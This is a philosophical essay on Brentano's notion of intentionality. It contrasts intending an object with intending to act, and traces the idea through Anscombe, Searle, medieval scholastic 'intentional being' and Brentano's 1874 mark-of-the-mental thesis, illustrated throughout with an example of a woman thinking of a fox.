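# Brentano's intentionality and what the hearer of a sign intends

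## What is the difference between intending an object and intending to act?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property that thoughts, beliefs, fears and wishes have of being about something. Suppose Nora's brother tells her, "There is a fox in the yard." She understands him and thinks of the fox, but she doesn't plan to do anything about it, even go and look. In the everyday sense of the word, she intends nothing. Philosophers who follow Franz Brentano, whose 1874 book brought the idea into the modern study of the mind, would say that she intends the fox, meaning only that her mind is directed at it.

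The two uses are easy to confuse, and introductions to the subject tend to begin with a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes an intention as one particular state of mind, with its own role in bringing about actions, and intentionality as a feature of beliefs, hopes, love, hatred and intentions alike. The word "intentionality" has itself had both meanings. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, used it to separate intentional actions from unintentional ones. According to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's encyclopedia article *Intentionality* (1967), Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, later revived the word to mean directedness.

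Nora's case also illustrates the remaining terms. Her brother's sentence is a sign, something she perceives that leads her to think of something else. She is the hearer because she takes in the sign and interprets it, so she would also be the hearer if he had left a note on the fridge. Her thinking of the fox is a mental act, and the fox is its object. The act's content is the way it presents the fox to her. Nora hasn't seen the fox and thinks of it only as a fox in the yard. Her brother can see it and thinks of it as the thin one with the torn ear, so his act has the same object as hers but a different content.

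"Act" is an awkward word here, because Nora didn't set out to do anything. Brentano's school used it for any episode of having something before the mind. The American philosopher John Searle disliked this usage because, he said, acts are things one does. Klawitter, in *Intentionality*, gives speech acts as the example. Being in a directed state is not doing something in that sense.

The brother's sentence is about the fox too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out a common view that words and pictures get their aboutness from the minds of the people who make or use them. The brother presumably also had a purpose in speaking, such as to warn or amuse Nora, but she can understand the sentence without sharing that purpose.

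A rough practical test for the everyday sense is whether a certain question "Why?" applies. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used this question to mark out intentional actions in *Intention* (1957), and she held that it still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason". If Nora dries her hands and goes to the window, and her brother asks why, she can say "to see it". If he asks why she is thinking of a fox, about all she can tell him is that he just mentioned one, which explains where the thought came from but doesn't give a purpose she had in thinking it.

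People do sometimes decide to think about something. A child who can't sleep may resolve to think about the fox and not about school. She intends to act, and if she succeeds, she also intends the fox. A person can therefore intend in both senses at once, but the senses are still distinct, since the child has a plan before she has the thought, while Nora has the thought without any plan.

### With a t and with an s

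"Intentional" and "intensional" sound the same but apply to different things. Intentionality is a property of states of mind and, perhaps derivatively, of signs. Intensionality, with an s, is a logical property of sentences, and there are two standard tests for it.

One test is to replace a phrase with another that refers to the same thing. Suppose Nora believes that the fox is in the yard, but doesn't know that this fox killed the neighbour's hens last week. Then "Nora believes that the fox is in the yard" is true, but "Nora believes that the animal that killed the neighbour's hens is in the yard" is false on the natural reading, even though both phrases refer to the same animal. Making the same replacement in "The fox is in the yard" doesn't change whether the sentence is true.

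The other test is whether we can infer that the object exists. "Nora is thinking of a fox in the yard" doesn't imply that there is a fox in the yard, because her brother may have been joking. "Nora is feeding a fox in the yard" does imply it. A sentence is intensional if either the swap or the inference fails.

The two words name different things, even though sentences about thoughts often fail these tests. Some sentences that aren't about minds fail them too. Chisholm noted that "New Zealand is devoid of unicorns" doesn't imply that there are any unicorns. Searle gave another example in a later encyclopedia article, also called *Intentionality*. Updated for Pluto's loss of planet status, it is that eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but there aren't necessarily more than seven planets, because the solar system could have formed with fewer. Swapping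 "the number of planets" for "eight" therefore makes a true sentence false. Seeing, on the other hand, is a directed state, but on Searle's account a report of it can pass the swap test. If Nora's brother saw the fox, and the fox is the hen-killer, then he saw the hen-killer, whether he knows it or not.

Searle also explained why the two properties so often occur together. Nora's belief represents the yard as having a fox in it. The sentence "Nora believes that the fox is in the yard" is a representation of that representation, so it must accurately report how she represents the fox. If "the fox" is replaced with a description she would not recognise, the sentence may misreport her belief. On this explanation, the failure of substitution belongs to the report, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the belief. That seems right, and it means the tests are useful evidence that a sentence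 describes a state of mind but do not define such a state.

### Anscombe's bow

In "The Intentionality of Sensation", a 1965 paper reprinted in a volume of her collected papers, *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe, 1981), Anscombe argued that the two senses of "intend" are closely related. Sir William Hamilton, the nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had spelled the logicians' word with an s to make it look like "extension". Anscombe kept the t because she took it to be the same word that people use about actions.

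The two senses are linked by a metaphor from archery. In Latin, *intendere arcum in* means to aim a bow at something, and from it came *intendere animum in*, to aim the mind at something. The medieval scholastics formed the technical noun *intentio* from the same verb. An archer intends in both senses, because she aims at a target and means to hit it. In Nora's case, the mind is aimed at something, but she doesn't intend to act.

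Anscombe wanted more than an etymology, and she listed three features of intended actions that have counterparts in objects of thought.

An action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. Anscombe gives the example of a man who deliberately uses a pen and is horrified to learn that it is Smith's. He meant to use that pen but did not mean to use Smith's pen, although they were the same pen. Similarly, Nora is thinking of the fox but not of the killer of the hens, although they are the same animal.

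What a person intends can also be less definite than what happens. Someone may mean to put a book down on the table without meaning to put it at any exact spot, though it will come to rest at one. Thoughts can be indefinite in the same way. Anscombe pointed out that one can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but one can't hit a man of no particular height. Similarly, Nora can think of a fox in the yard without thinking of it as male or female, though any fox there is one or the other.

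An intended action may never happen, just as the object of a thought, such as a fox, may not exist. When a person's tongue slips, for example, she says something other than what she meant to say.

Two of these three features are the tests from the logic of sentences, swapping names and inferring existence. The third, vagueness, is an addition, and Anscombe used it to connect the other two. A thought can leave a man's height open, so a true description that gives his height may be one under which nobody was thinking of him. The three features are aspects of a single fact about descriptions, which makes the comparison with action stronger than a list of resemblances would be. Thought, like action, depends on a description, but that doesn't make thinking of something a weak form of planning, since Nora's thought depends on a description without having any purpose behind it.

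Anscombe called a verb intentional if its direct object has these three features, as with "think of", "worship" and "shoot at". By that definition "to intend" is not an intentional verb, because it doesn't ordinarily take that kind of direct object. Anscombe admitted that this may look paradoxical, but it explains why "Nora intends the fox" sounds like bad English. As a rule of thumb, "intends" followed by a thing is usually the technical sense and "intends to" followed by a verb is the everyday one, though there are exceptions, such as "he intends mischief".

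Anscombe also explained cases of mistaken identity. In her example, a man out hunting aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. In one sense, he aimed at his father. Anscombe called the stag the intentional object of his aiming and his father its "material object", the real thing he was aiming at. We can identify the material object by finding another description under which he was aiming that does fit something in the scene. Here that description is "that dark patch against the foliage", and the patch was his father's hat with his father's head in it.

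Now suppose Nora does go to the window, sees a reddish shape under the hedge and thinks "there it is", but the shape is the neighbour's cat. The intentional object of her thought is a fox. The material object is the cat, picked out by the description "that reddish shape". Searle reserved "intentional object" for things that exist and fit the thought, so he would say that a belief in a fox that isn't there has a content but no object. Anscombe used the term for whatever the person is thinking of, real or not, which is closer to how Brentano's readers have generally talked.

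She would also have disputed what Searle said about seeing. She accepted that "see" has a use that requires the thing seen to be there. But people also say that they see rays shooting out of a lamp when they screw up their eyes, and she refused to dismiss this as a deviant use of the word. In this use, what they say can be true even though there are no rays.

### An intention among other directed states

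Searle gave less weight to the shared word. In *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, Zaibert (2003) quotes him calling the resemblance between "intention" and "Intentionality" an "obvious pun" that wrongly suggests ordinary intentions have a special role in the theory. Searle wrote "Intentional" with a capital I when he meant directedness, to distinguish the two senses. In *The nature of Intentional states*, the opening chapter of his book *Intentionality*, Searle (1983) lists intentions alongside other states: a belief must be a belief that something is so, a fear must be a fear of something, and an intention must be an intention to do something.

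Intending to act, the everyday sense of "intending", is one way of intending an object, the technical sense. If Nora resolves to drive the fox out, her mind is directed at something, as it would be if she merely feared the fox or wondered about it, but resolving is a particular way of being directed. Searle separated the content of a state from its "mode", the kind of state it is. Nora can believe that the fox will leave, hope that it will or wonder whether it will, all with the same content.

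Modes differ in what Searle called direction of fit. If Nora believes that there is a fox in the yard, her belief is supposed to match the yard, and if the yard is empty, the belief has to change. Searle called this the mind-to-world direction. If she plans to drive the fox out, the yard is supposed to change to match her plan, and the plan isn't false just because the fox is still there. This is the world-to-mind direction. Searle illustrated the contrast with Cinderella, who takes her foot as given when she shops for shoes and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot that fits it.

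Desires and intentions have the same direction of fit, but they differ in how they are fulfilled. If Nora only wants the fox gone and a dog frightens it away, she has what she wanted. But if she intended to drive it out herself, the dog has not carried out her intention, because an intention has to bring about its own fulfilment. Zaibert adds that only an action can fulfil an intention. It makes no sense, for example, to intend a fine day, though one can wish for one.

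Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, found the notion of direction of fit less clear than it looks. Searle had explained it through responsibility: when a belief fails, the fault lies with the mind, and when a desire fails, it lies with the world. But suppose Nora both believes and wants the fox to be gone by morning, and it is still there. In both cases the world has failed to match what she had in mind, so it is unclear what it means to put the fault in different places. Searle also argued that a person can put things right by saying that a belief was mistaken, but can't do that with a desire, a point Kissine traces to Anscombe's *Intention*. Kissine replies that this correctly describes how reasonable people behave after a disappointment, but is not a literal account of what made the two states different beforehand. He proposes replacing the metaphor with conditions on what causes what.

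The objection is a good one against direction of fit as a definition, but much weaker against using it to sort cases, since hardly anyone would confuse Nora's belief about the fox with her plan for it.

The two senses of "intend" differ most visibly in how they can fail. Anscombe distinguished mistakes in judgment from mistakes in performance, and Frost (2012) notes that readers usually explain this distinction by direction of fit. If Nora takes the cat for a fox, she has misjudged. If she knows where the fox is and means to shoo it into the lane, but opens the wrong door and lets it into the kitchen, her judgment about the fox was correct and the mistake is in what she did. Merely thinking of a fox, without believing anything about it, can't go wrong in either way.

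| | Intending an object (technical sense) | Intending to act (everyday sense) |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as its object | Anything a person can think of, believe something about or fear, such as the fox | Something the person means to do, such as driving the fox out |
| Whether it needs a plan | No | Yes, or at least a purpose |
| What counts as failure | It depends on the state. A belief fails if it is false: the animal is a cat, or the yard is empty. The person's mind was on a fox all the same | The person doesn't do what she meant to do: the fox stays, or a dog chases it off before she gets there |

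## What did the scholastics mean by intentional being?

Brentano said he got his idea of intentionality from the scholastics, the philosophers and theologians who taught in medieval Europe's schools and universities. They wrote a good deal about "intentional being" (*esse intentionale*), but some of them thought it existed in places where there is no mind, such as the air between an eye and a wall.

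The scholastics' noun *intentio* has two histories. One starts from the Latin verb for aiming a bow, which Anscombe emphasized. The other starts from the translation of the Arabic word *ma'na*, which covers "meaning", "idea" and "concept". Avicenna, a Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, wrote about the *ma'na* of a thing. When his book on the soul was translated into Latin in the twelfth century, *ma'na* became *intentio*.

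Avicenna's example is a sheep that perceives the hostility of a wolf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation in Medieval Philosophy*, he held that the outer senses take in sensible forms, which here would be the wolf's colour, shape and smell. Hostility is none of these, so Avicenna credited the sheep with an inner sense as well, the estimative faculty. The hostility it grasps is an *intentio*. An intention in this sense is something about the wolf that the sheep takes in, not an act of aiming.

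The distinction between first and second intentions, which medieval logicians relied on, also comes from Avicenna. Taieb (2021), in *Brentano and the Medieval Distinction Between First and Second Intentions*, gives the usual account, on which a first intention is a concept of things, such as *horse*, and a second intention is a concept of concepts, such as *species*. *Species* applies to the concept *fox*, not to the fox in Nora's yard. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican, thought that we form second intentions by comparison. Someone who has the concept *human being* compares it with Socrates and Plato, notices that it applies to both, and so forms the concept *species*. On the common medieval view, logic is the study of second intentions.

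### Form without matter

The idea of intentional being addresses a different problem, which is how a perceiver can take in a thing without becoming it. Aristotle answered that a sense receives a thing's form without its matter. The form is what makes the thing the way it is, such as round, hot or red, and the matter is the stuff that has the form.

When fire heats water, the water becomes hot as the fire is hot, and the form of heat has natural being in both. When someone looks at a red wall, her eye somehow takes in the red without turning red. In his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, Aquinas says that the form has natural being in the thing sensed and "intentional or spiritual" being in the sense. Aristotle had compared perception to pressing a gold signet ring into wax. The wax takes on the ring's image but none of its gold, and the perceiver likewise comes to resemble the thing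 in form but not in matter.

Wax pressed with a ring really acquires a new shape, so it is an imperfect analogy for the eye, which doesn't turn red when it sees red. Klima (2013), in *Three Myths of Intentionality Versus Some Medieval Philosophers*, points out that the impression is a negative, with a hollow wherever the ring has a ridge, so the wax isn't even similar to the ring in shape. But the hollows correspond to the ridges so exactly that a goldsmith could take an impression in clay, harden it and cast the same ring again. On Klima's reading, the ring's shape has intentional being in the wax because the wax's shape encodes it.

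Aquinas held that the colour of a wall has natural being in the wall and intentional being in the eye. For the wall to act on the eye, its colour must also pass through the air between them, and he said that it has only intentional being there too. His argument, which Klima quotes in Latin, was that if air took on colours the way walls do, nobody could see white and black through the same air. Suppose that one person looks at a white wall and another at a black door, and their lines of sight cross. The air at the crossing would have to be white and black at once. Since both people see well, the colours must be in the air in some weaker, incomplete way.

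The air in front of a lit wall has the wall's colour intentionally even if no one is there to see it.

Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle whom Latin readers knew well, attributed intentionality to the outer senses and to the media of perception. *Thomas Aquinas and Giles of Rome on the Reception of Forms* compares two leading commentators of the later thirteenth century and finds that both took "without the matter" to mean that the reception was intentional rather than natural, although they explained intentionality differently.

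Peter Olivi, a late thirteenth-century critic of Aquinas, thought the account unworkable. The scholastics called the form on its way from wall to eye a "species", and Olivi objected that a species with merely spiritual being could neither come from a physical colour nor affect a physical eye. The view of John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher, avoids this difficulty. According to Klima, Buridan held that the species is a real quality of the air or the eye, which they have only because the object acts on them, and which need not be the same kind of quality as the colour it corresponds to. This is the better way to understand the doctrine because it doesn't require a merely spiritual cause.

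### Why the air doesn't see

Aquinas also used intentional being to explain thought. He held that when I think of daffodils, their form is in my mind. But the same form is in the flowers, so one may ask why the daffodils aren't about my thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that the form is naturally present in the daffodils and intentionally present in the mind. The air is a problem for this answer, because colour is intentionally present in the air too, and the air doesn't think.

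In his questions on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, Buridan argued that sensing something must take more than having its species in oneself. If having the species were enough, he said, the air "would see and smell and hear", which it doesn't.

He also held that we see the wall by means of the species, the colour in the air, and don't see the species itself. People may still call the species "sensible", just as they call urine healthy because it indicates that the animal is healthy.

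Klima says, on behalf of both Aquinas and Buridan, that sensing also requires the perceiver to do something with what it receives. A sheep stores what it has seen, recognises the wolf the next time and runs, whereas the air only passes the colour on.

### The fox as thought of

Other scholastics used the same vocabulary for something that does require a mind. John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, separated the act of thinking from what the act presents. In his terms, Nora's thinking is "subjectively" in her soul because it is a real state of her soul, while the fox is there "objectively" because it is the object of her thought. Modern usage has more or less swapped the two words. Scotus called this objective being a diminished kind of being, between real being and none at all. Peter Auriol, a Franciscan of the next generation, wrote of the "intentional" or "apparent" being that things have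 insofar as someone cognises them.

Hervaeus Natalis, who headed the Dominican order from 1318 to 1323, seems to have been the first philosopher to use the abstract noun *intentionalitas*. He applied it to the object of thought. When Nora thinks of the fox, on his view, the fox has intentionality, because it stands to her mind in the relation of being thought of. He called this a "relation of reason", since being thought of does not change the fox. Philosophers now use the word in almost the reverse sense, and say that Nora's thought has intentionality because it is directed at the fox.

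Auriol considered the extra relation useless. He argued that the fox is related to Nora's mind because she thinks of it, so it would be circular to use that relation to explain its being thought of. Hervaeus replied that a thing has by nature an aptitude to be known, even if no one ever knows it. The relation rests on this aptitude, which Nora's act of thinking only activates. This avoids the circle, but it requires every fox to have an aptitude to be thought of by Nora.

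In an empty room, the colour in the air has intentional being in Aquinas's sense but not in the sense used by Scotus, Auriol and Hervaeus, because nobody is grasping it.

### Klima's case against the mark of the mental

Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are intentional. Philosophers now call this the mark of the mental. Klima counts it as the first of three modern "myths" that medieval philosophers would have rejected. The other two are that thoughts about unicorns need a special realm of objects, and that intentionality somehow defies logic.

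Klima's case against the first myth starts from Aquinas's claim that colour has intentional being in the air. Klima argues that having intentional being somewhere means that something there carries information about the thing that produced it. Carrying information about a thing is a way of being about it. So the air is about the wall, and since air has no mind, aboutness isn't peculiar to minds. The same would go for the fox's tracks in Nora's yard, which carry information about the fox even if rain washes them away before anyone sees them.

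Aquinas does state the premise about the air, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article agrees that for him intentionality can't be a mark of the mental. McDonnell (2015), in *Understanding and Assessing "Brentano's Thesis"*, adds that the scholastics found intentional being throughout nature: the sun has it in daylight, and a woodcutter has it in the axe he is using. Aquinas also had a narrower conception of the mind than Brentano did. He counted only the work of intellect and will as mental, so even the colour in a sheep's eye would have intentional being outside any mind.

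The step from intentional being to aboutness is weaker, because it depends on a modern idea of information that Klima brings to the texts. McDonnell quotes the historian Richard Sorabji's more cautious view that for Aquinas intentional being didn't imply awareness, "although it may have implied a message". A follower of Brentano could accept everything Aquinas says about the air and reply that nothing appears to the air in the way a wall appears to someone who looks at it. Buridan's argument supports this reply, since its conclusion is that having the species isn't enough for seeing.

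Buridan also proposed a feature that sets mental acts apart, and Klima uses it to dispel the third myth. Buridan said that we think of things by means of concepts, but fire doesn't heat water by means of a concept. He used this to explain why swapping names can make a true report of a thought false, as with Nora's fox and the killer of the hens. Klima himself calls this dependence on concepts characteristic of mental acts.

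Klima also speaks of a "consensus of medieval philosophers", but Aquinas and Buridan alone don't establish one. In Scotus's sense, objective being occurs only where a mind grasps something, which is half of what Brentano wanted. Hervaeus would still have objected to Brentano's wording, because he attributed intentionality to the thing known, not to the act of knowing it. So Klima is right that neither Aquinas nor Buridan would have accepted the sentence "only mental phenomena are intentional". But they would have rejected it in their own sense of "intentional", which leaves open whether it is true in Brentano's.

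### What Brentano took over

Brentano knew this literature well. He wrote his dissertation and another book on Aristotle, and was a priest for a time. When he wrote in 1874 of the "intentional inexistence" of an object, he thought he was merely repeating the scholastics.

According to McDonnell, Brentano kept the scholastics' contrast between intentional and natural being. The object of a thought isn't in the mind the way matches are in a matchbox, and Brentano agreed with the scholastics that it needs a different description. But he then treated "intentional" and "mental" as synonyms, which excluded cases outside the mind, such as the sun's intentional presence in daylight.

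Brentano also changed the account of what we perceive. For Aquinas, the form in the soul is a means of knowing the wall, and we normally notice it as little as we notice the words we are using. By 1874 Brentano had accepted John Locke's view of colours, sounds and warmth. Locke had warmed one hand and cooled the other, then put both in the same basin of water. The water felt cold to the warmed hand and warm to the cooled one, and Brentano took this to prove that neither warmth nor cold was in the water. So on McDonnell's reading, the red that a person sees exists only in her seeing of it, and is at most a sign of the light rays outside her.

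Brentano's later explanation suggests that he was closer to Scotus than to Aquinas. In a note of 1911 he remarked that the scholastics very often said "objective" where he had said "intentional", and that he had avoided "objective" because modern readers would take it to mean what really exists. He meant the way something is an object for a thinking subject. That sense does not apply to the air, to which Aquinas attributed intentional being. But Brentano's footnote of 1874 appeals to Aristotle's formula about the sensed object without its matter, the same formula that led Aquinas to this view.

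From the 1880s on, Brentano applied "intentional" to the relation between a mental act and its object, as well as to the object's way of existing. McDonnell and Taieb disagree about how much of this was new. McDonnell (2006), in *Brentano's Revaluation of the Scholastic Concept of Intentionality*, argues that the scholastics reserved directedness in this sense for the will. Aquinas did say that *intentio* means tending towards something else, but he was discussing the will, and he said that *intentio* is properly an act of the will. He wouldn't have counted Brentano's example of wanting tomorrow's weather to be good as *intentio*, because nobody can bring that about. Taieb holds instead that Augustine and Aquinas gave every mental act, including perception, an *intentio* towards its object.

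Taieb has the stronger case about the scholastics in general. Silva (2017) finds in Augustine, and in many medieval authors who followed him, a theory centred on attention and intentionality, in which we are the agents of our perceptions and material things don't cause them. Olivi held that every cognitive act requires an attention that reaches the object. McDonnell has a good case about Aquinas's strict usage, but "properly" allows for looser uses, and McDonnell himself notes that the scholastics spoke by analogy of a plant's striving towards the sun.

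They also disagree about whether Brentano's directedness reaches anything outside the mind. McDonnell says that the act and its object are both inside consciousness. Taieb relies on lecture notes from 1875, unpublished in Brentano's lifetime, in which Brentano wrote that what one presents to oneself is a first intention and the content is a second intention. Robert Kilwardby, a thirteenth-century scholastic, had also called things outside the mind first intentions, though the standard medieval distinction was different. On Taieb's reading, Nora thinks of the actual fox and becomes aware of the content of her thought only by reflecting on her thinking.

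The notes are brief lists, and Taieb concedes that they probably concern only conceptual thought, whereas McDonnell's best evidence is about colours and sounds. Taieb also doubts that Brentano could have made the scheme work, because in 1874 Brentano had treated the content as an object of the act. It is hard to see why the content should count as an object if Nora's mind passes through it to the fox, but if her mind is directed at the content, it may never reach the fox.

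## What did Brentano claim about mental phenomena in 1874?

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, Brentano set out to say what psychology is about. The word means "science of the soul", and Brentano did not object to the idea of a soul, but many philosophers of his day doubted that anyone ever encounters one. David Hume had looked inside himself and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain. Brentano therefore defined psychology as the science of mental phenomena, since these occur whether or not there is a soul that has them.

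Brentano defined psychology as the science of mental phenomena and natural science as the science of physical phenomena, so psychology has its own subject matter only if we can tell the two kinds apart. Alexander Bain, a Scottish psychologist, had found no positive feature common to all mental phenomena. In a review of *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* for the British journal *Mind*, R. Flint (1876) reported that Brentano thought Bain was wrong and proposed directedness as the common feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* lists directedness as one of six criteria in the book. Two others are that we perceive mental phenomena only inwardly and that they always appear as a unity.

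### Why a heard tone counts as physical

Brentano used "physical phenomenon" to mean what appears to us when we sense something, such as a colour, a smell or a tone. Today the term suggests something like an eclipse or a magnetic field. When Nora hears a note from a piano, the note she hears is a physical phenomenon and her hearing of it is a mental one. Both belong to her experience, so Brentano's distinction is between two parts of her experience, not between her mind and the piano.

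Brentano used "phenomenon" for appearances, in contrast to what "really and truly" exists. As evidence that the qualities we sense aren't in things, he cited Locke's basin of water and the fact that pressing on the eye can produce the same colours as light from an object. The note as Nora hears it therefore doesn't exist outside her hearing. Something outside her causes her to hear it, and Brentano called the phenomenon a sign of that cause, though an inadequate likeness of it. He thought science could show only that such causes exist and, probably, that they stand in relations like those we see between shapes and sizes.

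Nora may be wrong about the piano, but on Brentano's view she can't be wrong that she is hearing a note. He called this awareness inner perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered it the only perception in the strict sense, because the German word for perception, *Wahrnehmung*, literally means "taking-true", and only inner perception guarantees the truth of what is perceived.

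Flint asked whether what we perceive is so inseparable from our perceiving it that it must be at least partly mental too. The question is fair, since it is odd to call a note physical if it exists only in someone's hearing. Brentano's best answer is that the hearing is directed at the note, while the note, though it depends on the hearer's mind, isn't directed at anything. His distinction between mental and physical phenomena therefore relies heavily on directedness.

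### The passage

Brentano introduced directedness in one long sentence, using four phrases for it. He credited the first, "the intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object", to the scholastics. The "in" in "inexistence" means "inside", not "non-". The object exists in the mental act, as the note exists in Nora's hearing.

Brentano claimed in a footnote that, according to Aquinas, what is thought is intentionally in the thinker and what is loved is intentionally in the lover. The Logic Museum's *Intentional inexistence* prints nine passages, collected by Andrew Murray, in which Aquinas used the term "intentional" for a way of being. None of them describes a loved object as being in the lover. In one, Aquinas says that someone who desires a good thing wants to have it in its natural being (actual bread, for example), not in the intentional being it has for someone who only knows it. Brentano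 applied the scholastic word to love and desire more freely than his footnote suggests.

The second phrase is "reference to a content". The German word for "reference", *Beziehung*, also means "relation". In 1874 Brentano used "content" without distinguishing the way an act presents its object from the object itself. His student Kasimir Twardowski later drew that distinction.

Later philosophers kept the third phrase, "direction toward an object". Brentano immediately warned that "object" doesn't mean a thing here. "Thing" is the translators' word for his German *Realität*, a reality. A heard note can be an object in this sense even though it doesn't really exist.

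In Brentano's last phrase, "immanent objectivity", "immanent" means remaining within, and "objectivity" has Scotus's sense of being an object for a mind. Brentano admitted that his expressions were "not wholly unambiguous", and scholars still dispute how they relate to one another. In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane treats them as several ways of saying that every mental act has another phenomenon inside it.

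Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon has an object, then added that only mental phenomena do: "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Together, these claims make having an object the mark of the mental. Roderick Chisholm later recast them as a claim about the sentences we use to describe minds. W. V. Quine and Hartry Field, two other American philosophers, connected the thesis with the question of whether physical science can account for the mind, but Crane points out that this wasn't one of Brentano's concerns.

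Brentano's second claim, that physical phenomena have no objects, applies even to signs. When Nora's brother tells her about the fox, the words as she hears them are sounds, so for Brentano they are physical phenomena. On his view the sounds prompt Nora's understanding, which has the fox as its object, but they have no object themselves. He called physical phenomena signs of their causes and still denied that they had objects, so he can't have thought that being a sign was enough for having an object.

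### Three ways of having the same object

Brentano divided mental acts into presentations, judgements, and phenomena of love and hate. To have a presentation is to have something before the mind, whether by seeing, remembering, imagining or expecting it. When Nora's brother mentions the fox, she has a presentation of it. If she believes him, she also accepts the fox as existing, and if she thinks he is joking, she rejects it. Both are judgements. She may also be pleased about the fox or afraid of it. Brentano put feelings, desires and acts of will in the third class because each involves being for or against something.

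The object is the same in presentation, judgement, and love or hate. Nora can't disbelieve in the fox without having it in mind, and if she is afraid, she is afraid of the fox she believes in. Presentation is the basic act, and the other two each add an attitude towards what it presents. Searle's distinction between the mode of a state and its content has a similar purpose.

Brentano's account of judgement is the most unusual part of his scheme. He held that a judgement can simply accept or reject one presented object, whereas on the traditional view it combines two ideas, such as *fox* and *existing*. Flint predicted that hardly anyone would agree with Brentano, and thought that Brentano's own arguments tended to show that a judgement is only an expanded presentation. But someone who merely wonders whether the fox exists has already combined the two ideas and hasn't yet judged. She lacks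 the acceptance, and Brentano was right that another idea wouldn't supply it.

Even sensing involves more than presentation. Massin explains in *Brentano on Sensations and Sensory Qualities* that for Brentano a sensation includes a "blind" acceptance of its object. Nora takes the note to be there without forming any thought about it.

### Hearing a note and being aware of hearing it

Nora also knows, without having to investigate, that she is hearing the note. In his 1867 book on Aristotle's psychology, Brentano attributed this knowledge to an additional inner sense. In 1874 he gave that up and held that the hearing itself has two objects, with the note as its primary object and the hearing as its secondary object.

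In *Brentano on Consciousness*, Textor reconstructs the argument, which goes back to Aristotle. Suppose Nora hears a note, and her awareness of hearing it is a second, separate act. She can't be aware of hearing the note without being presented with the note, so the second act would present it as well. The note would then appear to her twice, once in each act, but it appears only once. The hearing and the awareness of it must therefore be a single act, which we can describe either by its relation to the note or by its relation to itself. Textor compares this act to a point on a line, which has no parts but can be to the left of one point and to the right of another.

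As Textor says, the argument depends on the premise that awareness of hearing also presents the note. Brentano found this evident and didn't argue for it. An opponent can say that this awareness gives Nora access only to her hearing, and that only the hearing presents the note, so nothing appears twice.

Brentano used this structure to defend the claim that there are no unconscious mental acts. His opponents had argued that if every act has to be conscious, then Nora's hearing requires an awareness of the hearing, which requires an awareness of that awareness, and so on without end. The regress can stop only at an act she isn't aware of, so they concluded that some mental acts must be unconscious. Brentano replied that the regress never starts, because the awareness of the hearing isn't a further act that would need its own awareness.

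This reply blocks the regress, but it doesn't prove that every mental act is conscious. The argument about the note shows at most that when Nora is aware of her hearing, her awareness isn't separate from it. It leaves open whether she could hear a note without being aware of hearing it. Brentano put the burden of proof on those who believed in unconscious acts and tried to explain their evidence in other ways. Suppose Nora is reading and notices the ticking of a clock only when it stops. Brentano distinguished being conscious of something from specifically noticing it, so he could deny that she had heard the clock unconsciously and say that she had been conscious of her hearing all along without noticing it. He also held that an act is as intense as the presentation of its object, so we are only faintly conscious of a faint act and may mistake it for an unconscious one. These explanations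 are reasonable for the clock, but they are so flexible that it is hard to imagine what evidence would have changed his mind.

Brentano distinguished inner perception from inner observation. Nora perceives her own anger while she is angry, but if she turns her full attention to studying it, it fades. She can study it afterwards in memory.

Husserl objected that the hearing isn't an object in the way that other things are. When Nora looks at a house, she sees it from one side and expects it to look different from another. As her view changes, she remains aware of the same house. Her hearing has no other sides, so she lives through it and doesn't encounter it as an object unless she reflects on it. But a heard note has no hidden side either, and Brentano called it an object because he used the word for whatever an act presents. Husserl identified a real difference between the house and the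 hearing, but it counts against Brentano only if "object" has Husserl's narrower meaning.

### Did Brentano have unicorns in mind?

On a common reading, Brentano was trying to explain how we can think of things that don't exist. Crane cites a version from the British philosopher Gabriel Segal, who says that Brentano wanted to know how anyone could think of a unicorn, and answered that such a thought has an object that exists only in the mind. According to Segal, Brentano then applied this answer to every thought, so that a person thinking of Paris would be thinking of a mental object and not the city.

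Crane agrees that in 1874 Brentano took intentional objects to exist only in the mind, but he rejects Segal's explanation. Brentano doesn't distinguish between objects that exist and objects that don't in the passage about inexistence. That distinction couldn't have been the source of his theory either, because he thought that no physical phenomenon really exists. For him the colour of an actual horse was just as much a mere appearance as the colour of Pegasus. He put objects inside mental acts because he thought that a science can study only appearances. Crane calls this position "methodological phenomenalism", a name he takes from Peter Simons. It differs from full phenomenalism, on which the world consists of appearances, because Brentano believed that appearances have causes behind them.

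The misreading is understandable because by 1911 Brentano had changed his view and was writing about objects that don't exist, and the standard English edition prints these later remarks with the 1874 text. It also includes notes by his editor Oskar Kraus, who presented the Brentano of 1874 as more of a realist about the physical world than he was.

Crane makes a strong case about Brentano's motive, but his account of the objects themselves works better for notes and colours than for foxes. Brentano's examples of what natural science studies are light, sound, heat, location and motion, all of which can plausibly be called appearances. Crane says that Paris, too, was simply a phenomenon for Brentano. But Nora hasn't seen the fox, and Brentano doesn't explain which appearance is in her mind when her brother tells her about it.

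### Is the object in the act the one Nora thinks of?

Fisette (2022), in *Brentano on Presenting Something as an Intentional Object*, describes two schools of interpretation. Chisholm belongs to the older one, which goes back to Brentano's follower Anton Marty. He found two theses in the 1874 passage. The psychological thesis is that mental acts refer to objects. The ontological thesis is that these objects have a special kind of being within the mind, less than actual existence but more than nothing. On this reading, Brentano introduced these objects to explain how mental acts refer.

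The difficulty is that Nora and her brother could never think of the same fox, because each would be thinking of an object inside his or her own mental act. Brentano later ridiculed the idea. He said that if the object of a promise were something in the mind, a man could promise to marry a mental entity and keep his promise by marrying a real woman. In a 1905 letter to Marty, he wrote that he had never identified the immanent object with the object presented.

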